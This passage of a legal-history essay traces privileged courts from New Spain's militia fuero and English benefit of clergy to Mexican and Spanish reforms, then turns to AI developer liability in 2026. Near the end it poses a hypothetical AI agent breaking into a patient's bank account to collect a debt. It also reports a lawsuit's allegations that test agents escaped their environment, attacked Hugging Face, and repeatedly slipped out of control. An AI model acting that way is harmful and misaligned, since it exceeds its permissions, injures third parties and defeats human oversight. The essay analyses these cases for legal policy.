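Free Black soldiers had to petition for many of the privileges they gained. Vinson finds that most of the fuero did not apply to the rank and file before about 1670, and that militiamen drafted their legal petitions with hired advisers. His most detailed evidence concerns exemption from tribute, a tax of 12 to 16 reales a year on free men of colour. The exemption was separate from the right to a military judge, but both depended on militia service, so the evidence gives some idea of the demand for membership.

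In the 1670s two captains in Veracruz, Agustín Torres and Manuel Fernández Morgado, asked the high court to exempt their militiamen from tribute. They told the court that the men served without pay and supplied their own weapons and uniforms. They had also learned from sailors that militiamen in Havana, Campeche and elsewhere already paid no tribute. The crown granted their request on 10 July 1679, after three years of inquiries. Other towns along the Gulf coast then sent petitions, and the crown in effect made a separate contract with each.

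Men then joined in unprecedented numbers. Officials complained that whole communities had enlisted, from boys to decrepit old men, and that some recruits lived more than thirty leagues from the nearest headquarters. Others served for a week, left, and told the tax collector that they had been soldiers. By the 1770s, as many as 300 people claimed the exemption in some towns with companies of only 50 men. The grants covered soldiers, their wives and their children, but in practice one enlisted man might also exempt his parents, brothers, nephews and grandchildren.

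Local officials often let this happen. They needed militiamen to man the coastal lookouts and guard prisoners, and some of them owned estates that were short of labour. In Acayucan in the 1780s, they feared that changing the tax would set off a rising by men who were already armed. The crown could still withdraw privileges, as it did with the exemption for children after the 1760s. Vinson, in *Bearing Arms for His Majesty*, concludes that the military reforms of that decade reduced the numbers and privileges of the free Black companies. The army as a whole was growing at the time, so a wider fuero for soldiers did not guarantee more protection for the men who had needed it most.

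### From Becket to the reading test

The English privilege began as a dispute much like the one in New Spain. Henry II was angry that church courts let clerics off lightly. The chronicler William of Newburgh reports that royal judges told the king clerics had committed more than a hundred killings since he took the throne in 1154. Under the Constitutions of Clarendon, which Henry issued in January 1164, an accused cleric would first answer in the king's court, then go to the church court for trial while a royal official watched. If he confessed or the church court convicted him, the Church was to stop protecting him, and the king's judges could punish him as a layman.

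Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, objected that this punished a man twice for one crime, since losing his clerical status was already a punishment. After four of Henry's knights murdered Becket in his cathedral in December 1170, the king could no longer insist, and in 1176 he conceded that clerics would not stand trial before lay judges, with a few exceptions such as offences against the forest laws.

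This settlement required the courts to identify clerics. In the thirteenth century a bishop's representative would come to court and claim the prisoner, and the judges might look for clerical dress and a tonsure, the shaved crown of a cleric. Neither was very reliable, and the class was already loosely defined, because it included men in minor orders who could marry and lived much like laymen. During the fourteenth century judges came to rely on a reading test instead. This was reasonable at first, when few laymen could read, but it became less so as schooling spread.

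By the end of the Middle Ages, a convicted prisoner would claim benefit of clergy, and an official would hand him a psalter to read from. The usual passage was the opening of Psalm 51, "Have mercy upon me, O God", which people called the neck verse because it saved the reader's neck. If the bishop's deputy answered *legit* ("he reads"), the prisoner escaped the gallows. A man who could not read might still pass if he had learned the verse by heart.

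Parliament accepted in 1489 that many of these clerks were laymen. It allowed anyone not in orders to claim the privilege only once, and had officials brand him on the thumb, with an M for murder or a T for other felonies, so that the next court would know he had already used it. The playwright Ben Jonson claimed the privilege after killing an actor in a duel in 1598. He pleaded guilty, read the required verse and was branded on the thumb.

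### Why judges tolerated it

Many convicted men successfully claimed clergy. The historian Lawrence Stone reported that 95 of the 204 men sentenced to death for a first offence in Middlesex between 1612 and 1614 did so, or 47 per cent. A. H. A. Hamilton's history of the Devon courts records that at the Lent assizes of 1598, 17 prisoners were condemned to hang, while 11 read, were branded and went free. Stone used his figure as evidence of how many ordinary men could read, but it is more reliable as evidence of how many escaped hanging, since some of them probably could not read at all.

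Judges had good reason to let them pass. Stealing goods worth more than a shilling was a felony punishable by death, and before regular transportation to the colonies began in 1718 the courts had few penalties between whipping and hanging. Under benefit of clergy, the convict instead lost his goods and was branded, and from 1576 a judge could also imprison him for up to a year. The brand also distinguished first offenders from repeat offenders, a distinction the law of felony did not otherwise make. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone had little sympathy for the privilege's origins, but he called what it had become "a merciful mitigation of the general law".

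Some judges objected to the pretence that a defendant could read. On circuit at Winchester in the 1660s, Sir John Kelyng watched the bishop's clerk hand the book to an old thief, who never looked at it. The clerk declared that the man had read. Kelyng had the question put again, got the same answer, and then handed the thief the book himself. The thief confessed that he could not read, and Kelyng fined the clerk five marks. The story shows that a poor man's life could depend on which judge heard his case.

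Benefit of clergy was also unfairly distributed. Women could not be ordained, so a woman could hang for a theft for which a literate man could be spared. Parliament gave women a limited equivalent for small thefts in 1624 but did not give them equal treatment with men until the 1690s. From 1547, peers could claim the benefit for a first offence without being branded, even if they could not read.

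### Enlistment and literacy

The two privileges spread in different ways. The crown decided who held the fuero militar, so even men who petitioned for it or crowded into the militia needed a grant. The army controlled the document that proved a man held the privilege. In Guatemala from 1791, a soldier's enlistment record with his commander's approval was enough to transfer him to military jurisdiction. This left the decision largely to an officer who wanted more men under his command, but the king could change the rules for everyone at once, as he did in 1714 and 1793.

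The English courts treated the ability to read as a sign of being a cleric, because the two usually went together. But people outside the clergy also learned to read, and so the thieves of Middlesex gained clerical status without any king granting it. Any legal definition that relies on a convenient marker carries this risk, including the definition of a covered developer in an AI bill. Parliament could hardly stop people from learning to read, so it limited the privilege by offence. Statutes between 1497 and 1576 removed it for crimes including a servant's killing of his master, murder, highway robbery, rape and burglary. Because these statutes named the crimes, they left much less to argue about than the Spanish rule on "atrocious" crimes.

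After Parliament abolished the reading test in 1706, anyone convicted of a first offence that still qualified could claim benefit of clergy, even with no education or connection to the Church. It had become a sentencing rule. Parliament abolished the benefit in 1827 and, in 1841, removed any remaining doubt about whether peers still had their own version.

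## How the privileged courts ended, and where they survived

By 1827 benefit of clergy had so little to do with the clergy that Parliament could abolish it without a quarrel with the Church. In Mexico and Spain the fueros still belonged to the clergy and the army, which were both powerful. Connaughton explains that colonial reform had stalled, leaving the clergy's fuero formally in force well into the nineteenth century. Legislators in both countries eventually made jurisdiction depend on the subject of the case instead of the person, and left the church and military courts only cases about the work of the Church or the army. A priest would answer to church judges for misconduct in administering the sacraments, and to the ordinary courts for an unpaid bill or a stabbing. A soldier would face a court martial for sleeping on guard duty. Debts were easy to classify under this rule, but crimes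 that soldiers committed against civilians while on duty were much harder, and Mexico's Congress did not give them to the ordinary courts until 2014.

### The Ley Juárez

The liberals who overthrew the dictator Antonio López de Santa Anna in 1855 made Juan Álvarez interim president and Benito Juárez, a lawyer from Oaxaca, minister of justice. On 23 November that year, Juárez issued the Juárez Law, formally the *Ley sobre Administración de Justicia y Orgánica de los Tribunales* (reprinted by the Instituto Nacional de Estudios Históricos de las Revoluciones de México). Much of it concerns court staffing, including doormen and cleaners, but Articles 42 and 44 caused the controversy.

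Article 42 abolished the special tribunals "with the exception of the ecclesiastical and military ones", and then reduced the powers of those two. Church courts were to "cease to hear civil matters", but would continue to try the clergy's common crimes until a later law settled the point. Military courts also lost their civil cases and kept "only purely military or mixed offences". The states could not vary any of this. Article 44 made the clergy's fuero in common crimes "waivable". So a priest accused of murder in December 1855 could still insist on a church judge, but a shopkeeper could sue him, or a captain's cook, for a debt in the ordinary courts.

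Article 45 of the law sent merchants' and miners' cases to the ordinary judges but required them to apply the ordinances of each trade, so merchants kept their separate rules without a separate court. The army kept its courts but lost some control over them when civilian judges replaced its legal advisers and the Supreme Court, sitting with seven generals, became the highest military court.

*La Ley Juárez* (González Navarro, 2006) follows the protests almost day by day. Archbishop Lázaro de la Garza of Mexico replied on 27 November that no cleric could validly waive the fuero, and asked the government to refer the matter to the pope. Juárez answered that the law did not touch religion and only restored an equality of rights that earlier sovereigns had upset by their favours. Bishop Munguía of Michoacán foresaw priests in public jails, and Bishop Labastida of Puebla complained that the government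 was treating the Church's fuero like the army's, when the Church's right was older than the state. The two sides were repeating the argument of the 1790s about whether the privilege came from God or from kings. Juan Bautista Morales, a retired Supreme Court judge, thought the law too generous. He cited a colonial royal order to argue that the clergy no longer had a fuero in common matters, so Article 42 had given them one. The commercial and mining tribunals approved of abolishing the fueros of priests and soldiers but protested against the loss of their own.

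Manuel Doblado, a liberal politician in Guanajuato, rebelled on 27 November under the slogan "Religión y Fueros" (religion and fueros). He gave up a month later, after the moderate Ignacio Comonfort had taken over the presidency, but other risings continued. The French envoy, Alexis de Gabriac, told his government that it was madness to fight an enemy as powerful as the clergy without the strength to contain it. Juárez had resigned by then or was about to, but his law stayed in place. Congress approved it in April 1856 by 82 votes to 1, although the deputy Francisco Zarco admitted that some members had left the chamber without voting.

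Historians still argue about how radical the law was. Brian Hamnett, a biographer of Juárez, calls it moderate, perhaps even conciliatory, when it was issued. González Navarro thinks nobody who has read the newspapers and diplomatic reports of the time can call it conciliatory. The encyclopedia entry *Ley Juárez* reports the historian Richard Sinkin's view that the law accepted a society made up of corporations. The wording supports Hamnett and Sinkin, since a priest could still choose a church judge for a murder charge, and some liberals in Congress complained about this. But the bishops still had good reason to be alarmed. If the government could take their civil cases without asking Rome, it could take the criminal ones next, and it had already announced in Article 42 that another law was coming.

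### Article 13

The Congreso General Constituyente's *Constitución Federal de los Estados Unidos Mexicanos* was sworn on 5 February 1857, within fifteen months of the Ley Juárez. Article 13 provided that nobody could be judged "by private laws, or by special tribunals", where "private laws" means laws made for particular people. It also barred any person or corporation from holding a fuero. It made no exception for the clergy, so the church courts lost the criminal cases that the Ley Juárez had left them.

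The constitution made an exception for the army, keeping military jurisdiction "solely for offences and faults that have exact connection with military discipline" and requiring legislators to define these cases "with all clarity". The exception clearly covers a deserter or a mutinous sergeant, but not a soldier who robs a tavern on his day off. A soldier who beats a prisoner while on patrol is a harder case, because he has committed an ordinary crime and also disobeyed the rules of his service. The constitution left that case to whoever wrote the military code.

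Article 13 also rejected the old idea that the fuero was part of a soldier's pay. In 1824 the politician Crescencio Rejón had opposed abolishing the fuero, arguing that soldiers would lose their most powerful incentive. The new article still allowed compensation for public service, but only in amounts fixed by law.

Conservatives rejected the constitution and fought a three-year civil war against it. Juárez, who led the liberal side as president, later said that his law of 1855 had sparked the conflict. Mexico had abolished the clergy's fuero by statute, and the liberals' military victory kept it abolished.

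### Spain's decree of 1868

Spain reached a similar result after the revolution of September 1868, which drove out Isabella II. In December the provisional government merged the special fueros into the ordinary jurisdiction by decree. The decree's preamble traces the idea to Article 248 of the Cádiz constitution, which provided for a single fuero "for all classes of persons" in common civil and criminal cases, though it still exempted the clergy and the army.

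The minister's reasons were mostly practical. While two judges disputed who had jurisdiction over a case, criminals went unpunished and creditors weren't paid, and a debtor in bad faith could use his fuero to gain time. Several sets of courts applied the same codes without a common superior, so they interpreted them in contradictory ways and nobody could be sure of his rights. The minister also expected to save money.

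Article 1 gave the ordinary courts sole power over the clergy's civil cases and common crimes. Church courts kept sacramental matters, benefices and church offences. They also kept marriage annulments and separations, but a wife's claim for maintenance now went to an ordinary judge. Retired soldiers lost the fuero, as did soldiers' wives, children and servants, even when the soldier was still serving.

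Soldiers on active service kept much more of their separate jurisdiction than soldiers in Mexico did. The decree sent them before ordinary judges for listed offences, including counterfeiting, smuggling, adultery and robbery in a gang, but left nearly everything else to the army. A serving soldier who murdered a shopkeeper would still go before military judges, although the murder had nothing to do with discipline. According to the preamble, this exception was "not granted in their favour, but in that of society", because armed men needed quicker and harsher punishment. In April 1869 a minister wrote in the Gaceta de Madrid that he would have liked to unify the fueros completely. He added that a man subject to the hard law of the army deserved protection and should not lose still more of his standing. The government thus defended military courts both as stricter than ordinary ones and as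 a protection soldiers should keep. Either may have been true of particular courts, but neither document gives sentencing figures.

### The Concordat of 1953

The 1868 decree left room for a later agreement with the Holy See about the clergy. General Franco's dictatorship made one on 27 August 1953, when Spain was diplomatically isolated and papal recognition was valuable to it. Under Article XVI of the Concordat, printed in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 1953), the Holy See "consents" to state courts trying clergy for ordinary crimes. The verb implies that this jurisdiction was the Church's to give, whereas the 1868 decree had assumed it belonged to the state. *El "privilegium fori" de los eclesiásticos*, by a Spanish canon lawyer, defended the Church's position, arguing that people call the clergy's fuero a privilege only because they wrongly treat the state's jurisdiction as universal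 and the Church's as special.

The consent had conditions. A judge needed the local bishop's permission to proceed against a priest, and the bishop could refuse in writing "for grave reasons". If he agreed, the court had to take precautions "to avoid all publicity". A convicted priest would serve his sentence in a religious house, or at least apart from lay prisoners. A bishop could appear before a lay judge only with the Holy See's permission. Civil suits required only that the bishop be notified, so the shopkeeper of 1855 could still have collected his debt.

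Martín de Santa Olalla Saludes (2016), in *El Concordato de 1953 y la España católica*, counts 65 refusals by bishops between January 1968 and March 1972. The figures apparently come from a November 1972 government report on the Church's breaches of the Concordat, so the government compiled them while in dispute with the Church. They don't include the number of requests, so they don't show what share the bishops refused. The Basque dioceses of Bilbao and San Sebastián account for 29 of the 65, Barcelona for 11 and Cartagena-Murcia for 10. Most of the charges concerned state security, and 35 were for "illegal propaganda".

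The individual cases differ from what the arguments of New Spain's royal lawyers would suggest. José María Setién, a professor and later a bishop, had given a lecture in September 1968 on legal security and the rights of minorities. José María Javierre, a priest who edited a Seville newspaper, had published an article in 1971 about unemployment among cotton pickers. His archbishop refused consent, arguing, among other things, that the article was accurate. Even Marcelo González, an archbishop of Barcelona close to the regime, protected a priest accused of presiding over an unauthorised meeting about amnesty for prisoners. Other bishops cited pastoral reasons, which the Concordat did not oblige them to explain, or said that the priest was mentally ill.

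Very few of these charges would have been crimes in a democracy, so the 65 refusals are better evidence of what a superior's veto does when the ordinary courts are unjust than of impunity for dangerous priests. Like the Black militiamen of New Spain, these priests had reason to fear the ordinary judge, and the fuero protected them. But it protected them because they were priests, and a printer or a factory worker who had handed out the same leaflet went to trial. Twenty-five Spanish theologians made this objection when they asked for the fuero's abolition. *Hay que poner al día el Concordato*, in the newspaper Informaciones, reported that they thought the Church should not claim freedoms of speech and action for its ministers that other citizens lacked.

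The privilege also failed to protect many priests. With the bishop's consent, a convicted priest might serve his sentence in a separate building attached to the prison at Zamora, which held mostly Basque and Catalan nationalists. Bishop Antonio Palenzuela of Segovia publicly denounced the bad conditions there, and the authorities nearly prosecuted him for it.

By the 1970s the Church wanted to be rid of the fuero, which the legal historian Alberto de la Hera describes as having become a burden to it. The Church also wanted a revised Concordat to end the state's part in choosing bishops, but Franco would not give up that power. De Echeverría explains in *La recíproca renuncia de la Iglesia y del Estado de los privilegios* (1977) that the two privileges had no legal connection. The negotiators paired them because these privileges had caused the worst quarrels, and resolving those would make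 it easier to settle the rest. Franco died in November 1975, and the two sides signed an agreement eight months later.

The agreement, which the BOE published as *Instrumento de Ratificación de España al Acuerdo entre la Santa Sede* (1976), repealed Article XVI. Since then, the authorities have only had to notify the bishop when a priest faces criminal charges. Church courts keep sole power over offences that break only church law, and judges may not question a priest about what he learned through his ministry. The preamble describes the equality of all citizens before the courts as urgent. The Church had fought a civil war over the fuero in Mexico, but in Spain it gave the privilege up by agreement. By 1976 the privilege was embarrassing the Church, which also had something to gain in exchange for it.

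### Soldiers and civilians in Mexico

Mexico's 1917 constitution kept Article 13 with small changes. Military courts would try offences "against military discipline" but, in the text that the Supreme Court (SCJN) reproduces, could "in no case and for no reason" extend their jurisdiction to people outside the army. The drafters were thinking of civilian defendants. A civilian tortured by a soldier was also outside the army, but for most of the twentieth century lawyers did not read the clause as entitling the victim to have the case heard in an ordinary court.

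The military code of 1933 then defined what the constitution of 1857 had left open, which crimes counted as offences against discipline. Article 57 included any ordinary crime, even murder, rape or kidnapping, that a soldier committed while on duty or in connection with it. The constitution had required an exact connection with discipline, but under the code being on duty was enough. Jurisdiction formally depended on the subject of the case, but in practice a soldier on patrol had almost the same protection as under the old fuero.

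On 25 August 1974, soldiers at a roadblock in the state of Guerrero took Rosendo Radilla Pacheco, a former mayor of Atoyac who wrote ballads, off a bus. They let his eleven-year-old son, who was travelling with him, go. Witnesses later saw Radilla in the Atoyac barracks, but his family never saw him again. In 2005 a special prosecutor charged a general, Francisco Quirós Hermosillo, but the ordinary courts passed the case to a military judge. Quirós died in 2006, and the military judge closed the case.

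Radilla's family took Mexico to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states that have accepted its authority. On 23 November 2009, in *Radilla Pacheco v. Mexico*, the court held that military courts must not try soldiers for violating the human rights of civilians, and ordered Mexico to change Article 57. In 2011, the Mexican Supreme Court told the country's judges to follow the ruling. In June 2014, Congress amended the code so that ordinary courts now try soldiers whose victims are civilians. Military courts kept cases in which one soldier abuses another.

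Human Rights Watch (2011) used official figures in *Neither Rights Nor Security* to track how the military system handled such complaints. Between 2007 and the first half of 2011, military prosecutors opened 3,671 investigations into abuses of civilians, and military courts convicted 15 soldiers. By April 2012, the organisation's count had risen to nearly 5,000 investigations and 38 soldiers sentenced. Even the later figures, which give the higher rate, amount to only about one conviction for every 130 investigations. That is very low for a system whose defenders had long said that it punished soldiers more severely than civilian judges would. Some of the complaints were no doubt false or trivial, and others were still open. A backlog was also likely, because army deployments against drug traffickers had grown quickly.

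The reform allows a rough comparison of military and civilian prosecutions. *Overlooking Justice*, published in 2017 by the Washington Office on Latin America, a research and advocacy group, found that federal civilian prosecutors had opened 505 investigations into soldiers' crimes against civilians between 2012 and 2016, which had led to 16 convictions. That is about one conviction for every 32 investigations, or roughly four times the best military rate. The two sets of figures cover different years and probably different kinds of complaint, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of changing courts. About 97 per cent of the civilian investigations had also produced no conviction. The group partly blamed the army, which still ran parallel investigations and controlled the witnesses and records after trials moved to civilian courts.

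### Sexual abuse and the Catholic Church

Control of evidence mattered even more in the Catholic Church's handling of sexual abuse, because the priests involved had no legal exemption. An American priest accused of raping a child in 1975 had no right to a church judge, and any prosecutor who knew of the accusation could have charged him in the ordinary courts. A bishop could also discipline him under canon law, just as a hospital can dismiss a doctor whom the state is prosecuting. But bishops often sent such men for treatment or moved them to another parish, and told nobody outside the Church.

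*The Nature and Scope of the Problem of Sexual Abuse of Minors by Catholic Priests and Deacons in the United States* (John Jay College of Criminal Justice, 2004) measured the result. The American bishops commissioned the study from John Jay, a public college in New York. Dioceses and religious orders filled in questionnaires from their own files, and nearly every diocese took part, but the researchers could count only what church officials had recorded and chose to report. They found accusations against 4,392 priests and deacons for 1950 to 2002, about 4 per cent of those in ministry. According to the files, the police knew of accusations against 1,021 of them, fewer than one in four. Prosecutors charged 384, courts convicted 252, and at least 100 went to prison.

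About 6 per cent of the accused men had a criminal conviction. The other 94 per cent may have avoided one for reasons other than the Church's protection. Some may have been innocent, and two thirds of the accusations had reached the Church only since 1993, often decades after the abuse. Some 3,300 accusations concerned priests who were already dead. In many other cases the time limit for prosecution had run out, and in *Stogner v. California* (2003) the US Supreme Court barred states from reviving expired prosecutions. Prosecutors also find child abuse hard to prove, whoever the suspect is. *Prosecution of Child Abuse* (Theodore Cross and colleagues, 2003), a review of 21 American studies, found that child abuse was less likely to lead to charges than most other serious crimes.

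The low figure for reports to the police is harder to explain innocently. A prosecutor might drop a case because the evidence was weak, but he could not assess evidence that nobody had brought him. Part of the gap still has innocent explanations. Some families asked for secrecy, there was little point in reporting a man who had died, and American law did not always require clergy to report what they knew. The study cannot separate these reasons from a bishop's wish to avoid scandal.

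England and Wales had a national inquiry with powers to demand documents and witnesses. In its report on the Roman Catholic Church, the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (2020) found that between 1970 and 2015 the Church had received complaints against more than 900 people connected with it, including monks and volunteers as well as priests. There were 177 prosecutions and 133 convictions. About one accused person in seven was convicted, more than twice the American share, but the populations differ and the inquiry's figures also depend on complaints that the Church had recorded. Three quarters of the prosecutions succeeded, which suggests that juries and judges were willing to convict clergy once a case reached them, something the old fuero had prevented. This rate does not show how many of the remaining suspects were guilty, because prosecutors choose their stronger cases.

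In Spain, the 1976 agreement still protects what a priest learns through his ministry, and the boundary between church and state jurisdiction remains in dispute. Roca, in *Colaboración de los Tribunales eclesiásticos con los estatales*, asks whether the limits on cooperation between church and state courts are a remnant of the fuero or follow from the state's lack of jurisdiction over church matters. In December 2019 Pope Francis removed one obstacle to cooperation by lifting the "pontifical secret", a strict duty of confidentiality, from the Church's abuse proceedings, so officials could no longer cite it as a reason to withhold a file from the police.

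## Liability shields and special liability rules for AI developers

American law in late 2026 gives AI developers no courts of their own and no general protection from lawsuits. Anyone harmed by an AI system must sue in the ordinary courts, under rules that judges developed for negligence and defective products. Some proposals in Congress would shield developers from liability if they publish enough about their products, while others would hold developers liable no matter how careful they had been.

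### What an injured person must prove

Suppose a dental practice uses an AI agent to collect unpaid bills. The agent breaks into a patient's online bank account and pays the practice what she owes. Her rent payment then fails, and she loses her flat. To recover from the practice, the deployer, she would have to prove that it had been careless, perhaps by giving the agent open access to the internet and never checking what it did. To recover from the developer in negligence, she would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have tested the model better or restricted it more. The evidence is in the developer's records, which she can demand once she has sued, but she would need an expert to interpret them, and the expert might cost more than she lost.

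She could also argue that the agent was a defective product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes courts beginning to accept such claims. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot over her fourteen-year-old son's suicide, and the judge let her product liability claim proceed without deciding whether the chatbot was defective. Product law assumes a fixed design, like that of a ladder, but a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data.

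The practice would probably blame the model, and the developer would blame the practice's instructions. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents for deciding between them. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

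If the practice had employed a human debt collector who broke into the account, the case would be much easier. He would have committed a crime, and the practice might have to compensate the patient even if it had supervised him properly, because employers are liable for many wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a wrong for which someone else would be liable. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, and neither the dentist nor the developer intended a break-in. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warned that an agent's actions might be a crime if a person had carried them out, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

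The gap is narrower than the quotation suggests. If the patient can show that either company was careless, she has an ordinary negligence claim, whatever the agent "intended". She has no claim if both were careful. If one was careless but she can't prove it, she is legally entitled to compensation but gets none, and this may turn out to be the more common problem. Some scholars would close the gap by making the agent itself liable, but most of the bills in Congress would place liability on the companies.

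Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more hopeful about existing law at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he praised the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations, and he thought that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used. But he accepted that hacking laws written for human intruders might fail for lack of intent, and he encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

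### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing how far existing law reaches. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition statute and on public nuisance, a long-established legal claim against endangering or obstructing the public. Neither claim requires Bonta to prove what an AI agent intended.

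Bonta's case is about OpenAI's own conduct. He alleges that the company left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew were dangerous, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He calls the attack entirely foreseeable and dismisses talk of rogue AI as a distraction. If he can prove this, Weil's gap doesn't arise, because a company that foresees an attack and fails to guard against it has been careless in the ordinary sense.

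These are one side's allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The point about other labs may help OpenAI with the public, but it is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness, because an entire industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs then carried them.

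The public nuisance claim is less certain. California courts accepted the theory against lead paint makers, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it in a 2021 case against an opioid maker. A court could therefore dismiss the nuisance claim without deciding whether OpenAI was careful.

Whatever the result, the suit won't settle whether a victim can recover damages. Bonta wants civil penalties, an order changing how OpenAI works, and the surrender of any profits from the practices he objects to. He isn't seeking damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. His trouble getting evidence is also discouraging for private plaintiffs. He says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A state with subpoena powers may eventually get more, but the dental patient would have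 to seek the same kind of evidence at her own expense.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors if a "learned professional", such as a doctor or a lawyer, was using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before release: a model card, which covers training data, test results, limitations and safeguards, and a separate model specification. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures. The developer may redact trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

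If a radiologist's software missed a tumour, for example, the patient could still sue the radiologist for malpractice in the ordinary courts under the ordinary rules. If she sued the developer, the same court would ask whether the developer had published the required documents and kept them up to date. If it had, she would recover nothing from it. Of the four things a carve-out may change, the bill changes the rule and the payment but not the judge. It also gives the industry some influence over who qualifies. A model card must follow "industry standards" and be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so if every developer published thin model cards, a thin one might be enough.

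The immunity doesn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer also has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and it loses protection for later harm caused by its failure to update. This last condition protects patients less than it appears to, because a patient would have to show that the missing update caused her injury, perhaps by proving that her radiologist would have read the new warning and acted on it.

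In the bill's findings, Lummis argues that uncertainty about who pays for AI errors discourages professionals from adopting useful tools, and that professionals have a duty to understand the tools they use. The argument is plausible for a lawyer who files a brief without checking whether the cases in it exist. It is less plausible for the radiologist, who can read that the software misses three tumours in a hundred but cannot tell which three. The developer is also better placed to reduce the number of misses. If the radiologist's insurer pays for every miss, the developer has less reason to spend money on improving the software, although it might still lose customers to a more accurate rival.

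Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed in 2026, goes further for a smaller group of companies. It would protect developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must have published safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Read literally, the bill would protect a careless developer from liability for critical harms but not for smaller ones. Like the RISE Act, it leaves cases in the ordinary courts but changes the rules on liability and payment.

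That result makes some sense if the aim is to keep developers solvent. A single verdict after a disaster could bankrupt a company that had followed the best practice of its day, and investors may refuse to fund work that carries such a risk. This is the most serious argument for a shield, particularly while nobody can say what a court will consider reasonable care. But when the developer is immune, the losses fall on the injured, their insurers or the taxpayer. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would also limit the developer's exposure, while still giving victims some compensation. Uncertainty about the standard of care isn't unique to AI, either. Ohm argued that common-law courts have repeatedly worked out standards for new things by deciding cases, which they can't do if a statute stops the cases from being heard.

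### Overriding state regulation and barring lawsuits

Much of the argument in Washington is about preempting state AI laws. Overriding these laws need not protect developers from suits, though people often discuss the two as if they were the same. For example, Congress could abolish a state's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data while leaving every injured person free to sue.

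The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that the House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives two Californian examples of such laws, a law on training-data summaries and part of a law on watermarking AI images. The draft would keep state rules on how people use AI after its release, civil rights and privacy law, and "remedies available under the common law, including product liability claims". Large developers would face new federal duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits, and private certifiers would assess their work.

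The draft changes none of the four elements for a person suing over an injury. The same judge hears her claim under the same rules. The draft might still affect her evidence, since a training-data summary could help someone who alleges that a chatbot learned dangerous advice from a particular source. On the other hand, the federal duties would also produce documents, and a developer that had broken its published safety plan would have to explain the breach in court.

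Many observers expected the draft to fail because of opposition from industry and members of Congress, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that in July the draft's sponsors introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill.

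In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill, but its text was not public. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

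The effect on lawsuits would depend on how the final text described the state laws it displaced. Charles Riegel lost his claim over the burst catheter because the federal statute barred additional state "requirements", which the Supreme Court read to include the duties that juries enforce in ordinary negligence cases, even though the statute did not mention lawsuits. Under the Senate plan, as under medical device law, the government can keep a product off the market. If Congress gave officials that power and also barred additional state "requirements" for AI models, developers would have a good argument that *Riegel* protected them. A sentence preserving common-law claims, like the one in the House draft, would largely answer that argument.

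A savings clause can cause trouble if it is too broad. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft of the Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers and override certain state AI laws. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) points out that the draft would also let states give greater protection than the federal law, and that its general savings clause may leave much state law in place. That would undermine the single federal rulebook the draft is meant to create, though it would probably benefit injured people.

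### Protection for companies that report attacks

A narrower shield protects companies that report incidents. The White House's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, took up the idea on 12 November 2026, but published accounts disagree about whom it would protect. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) says officials discussed ways to let critical infrastructure providers, such as power suppliers and hospitals, describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. These providers would usually be the victims. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says instead that the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for twelve months for AI companies that report serious incidents.

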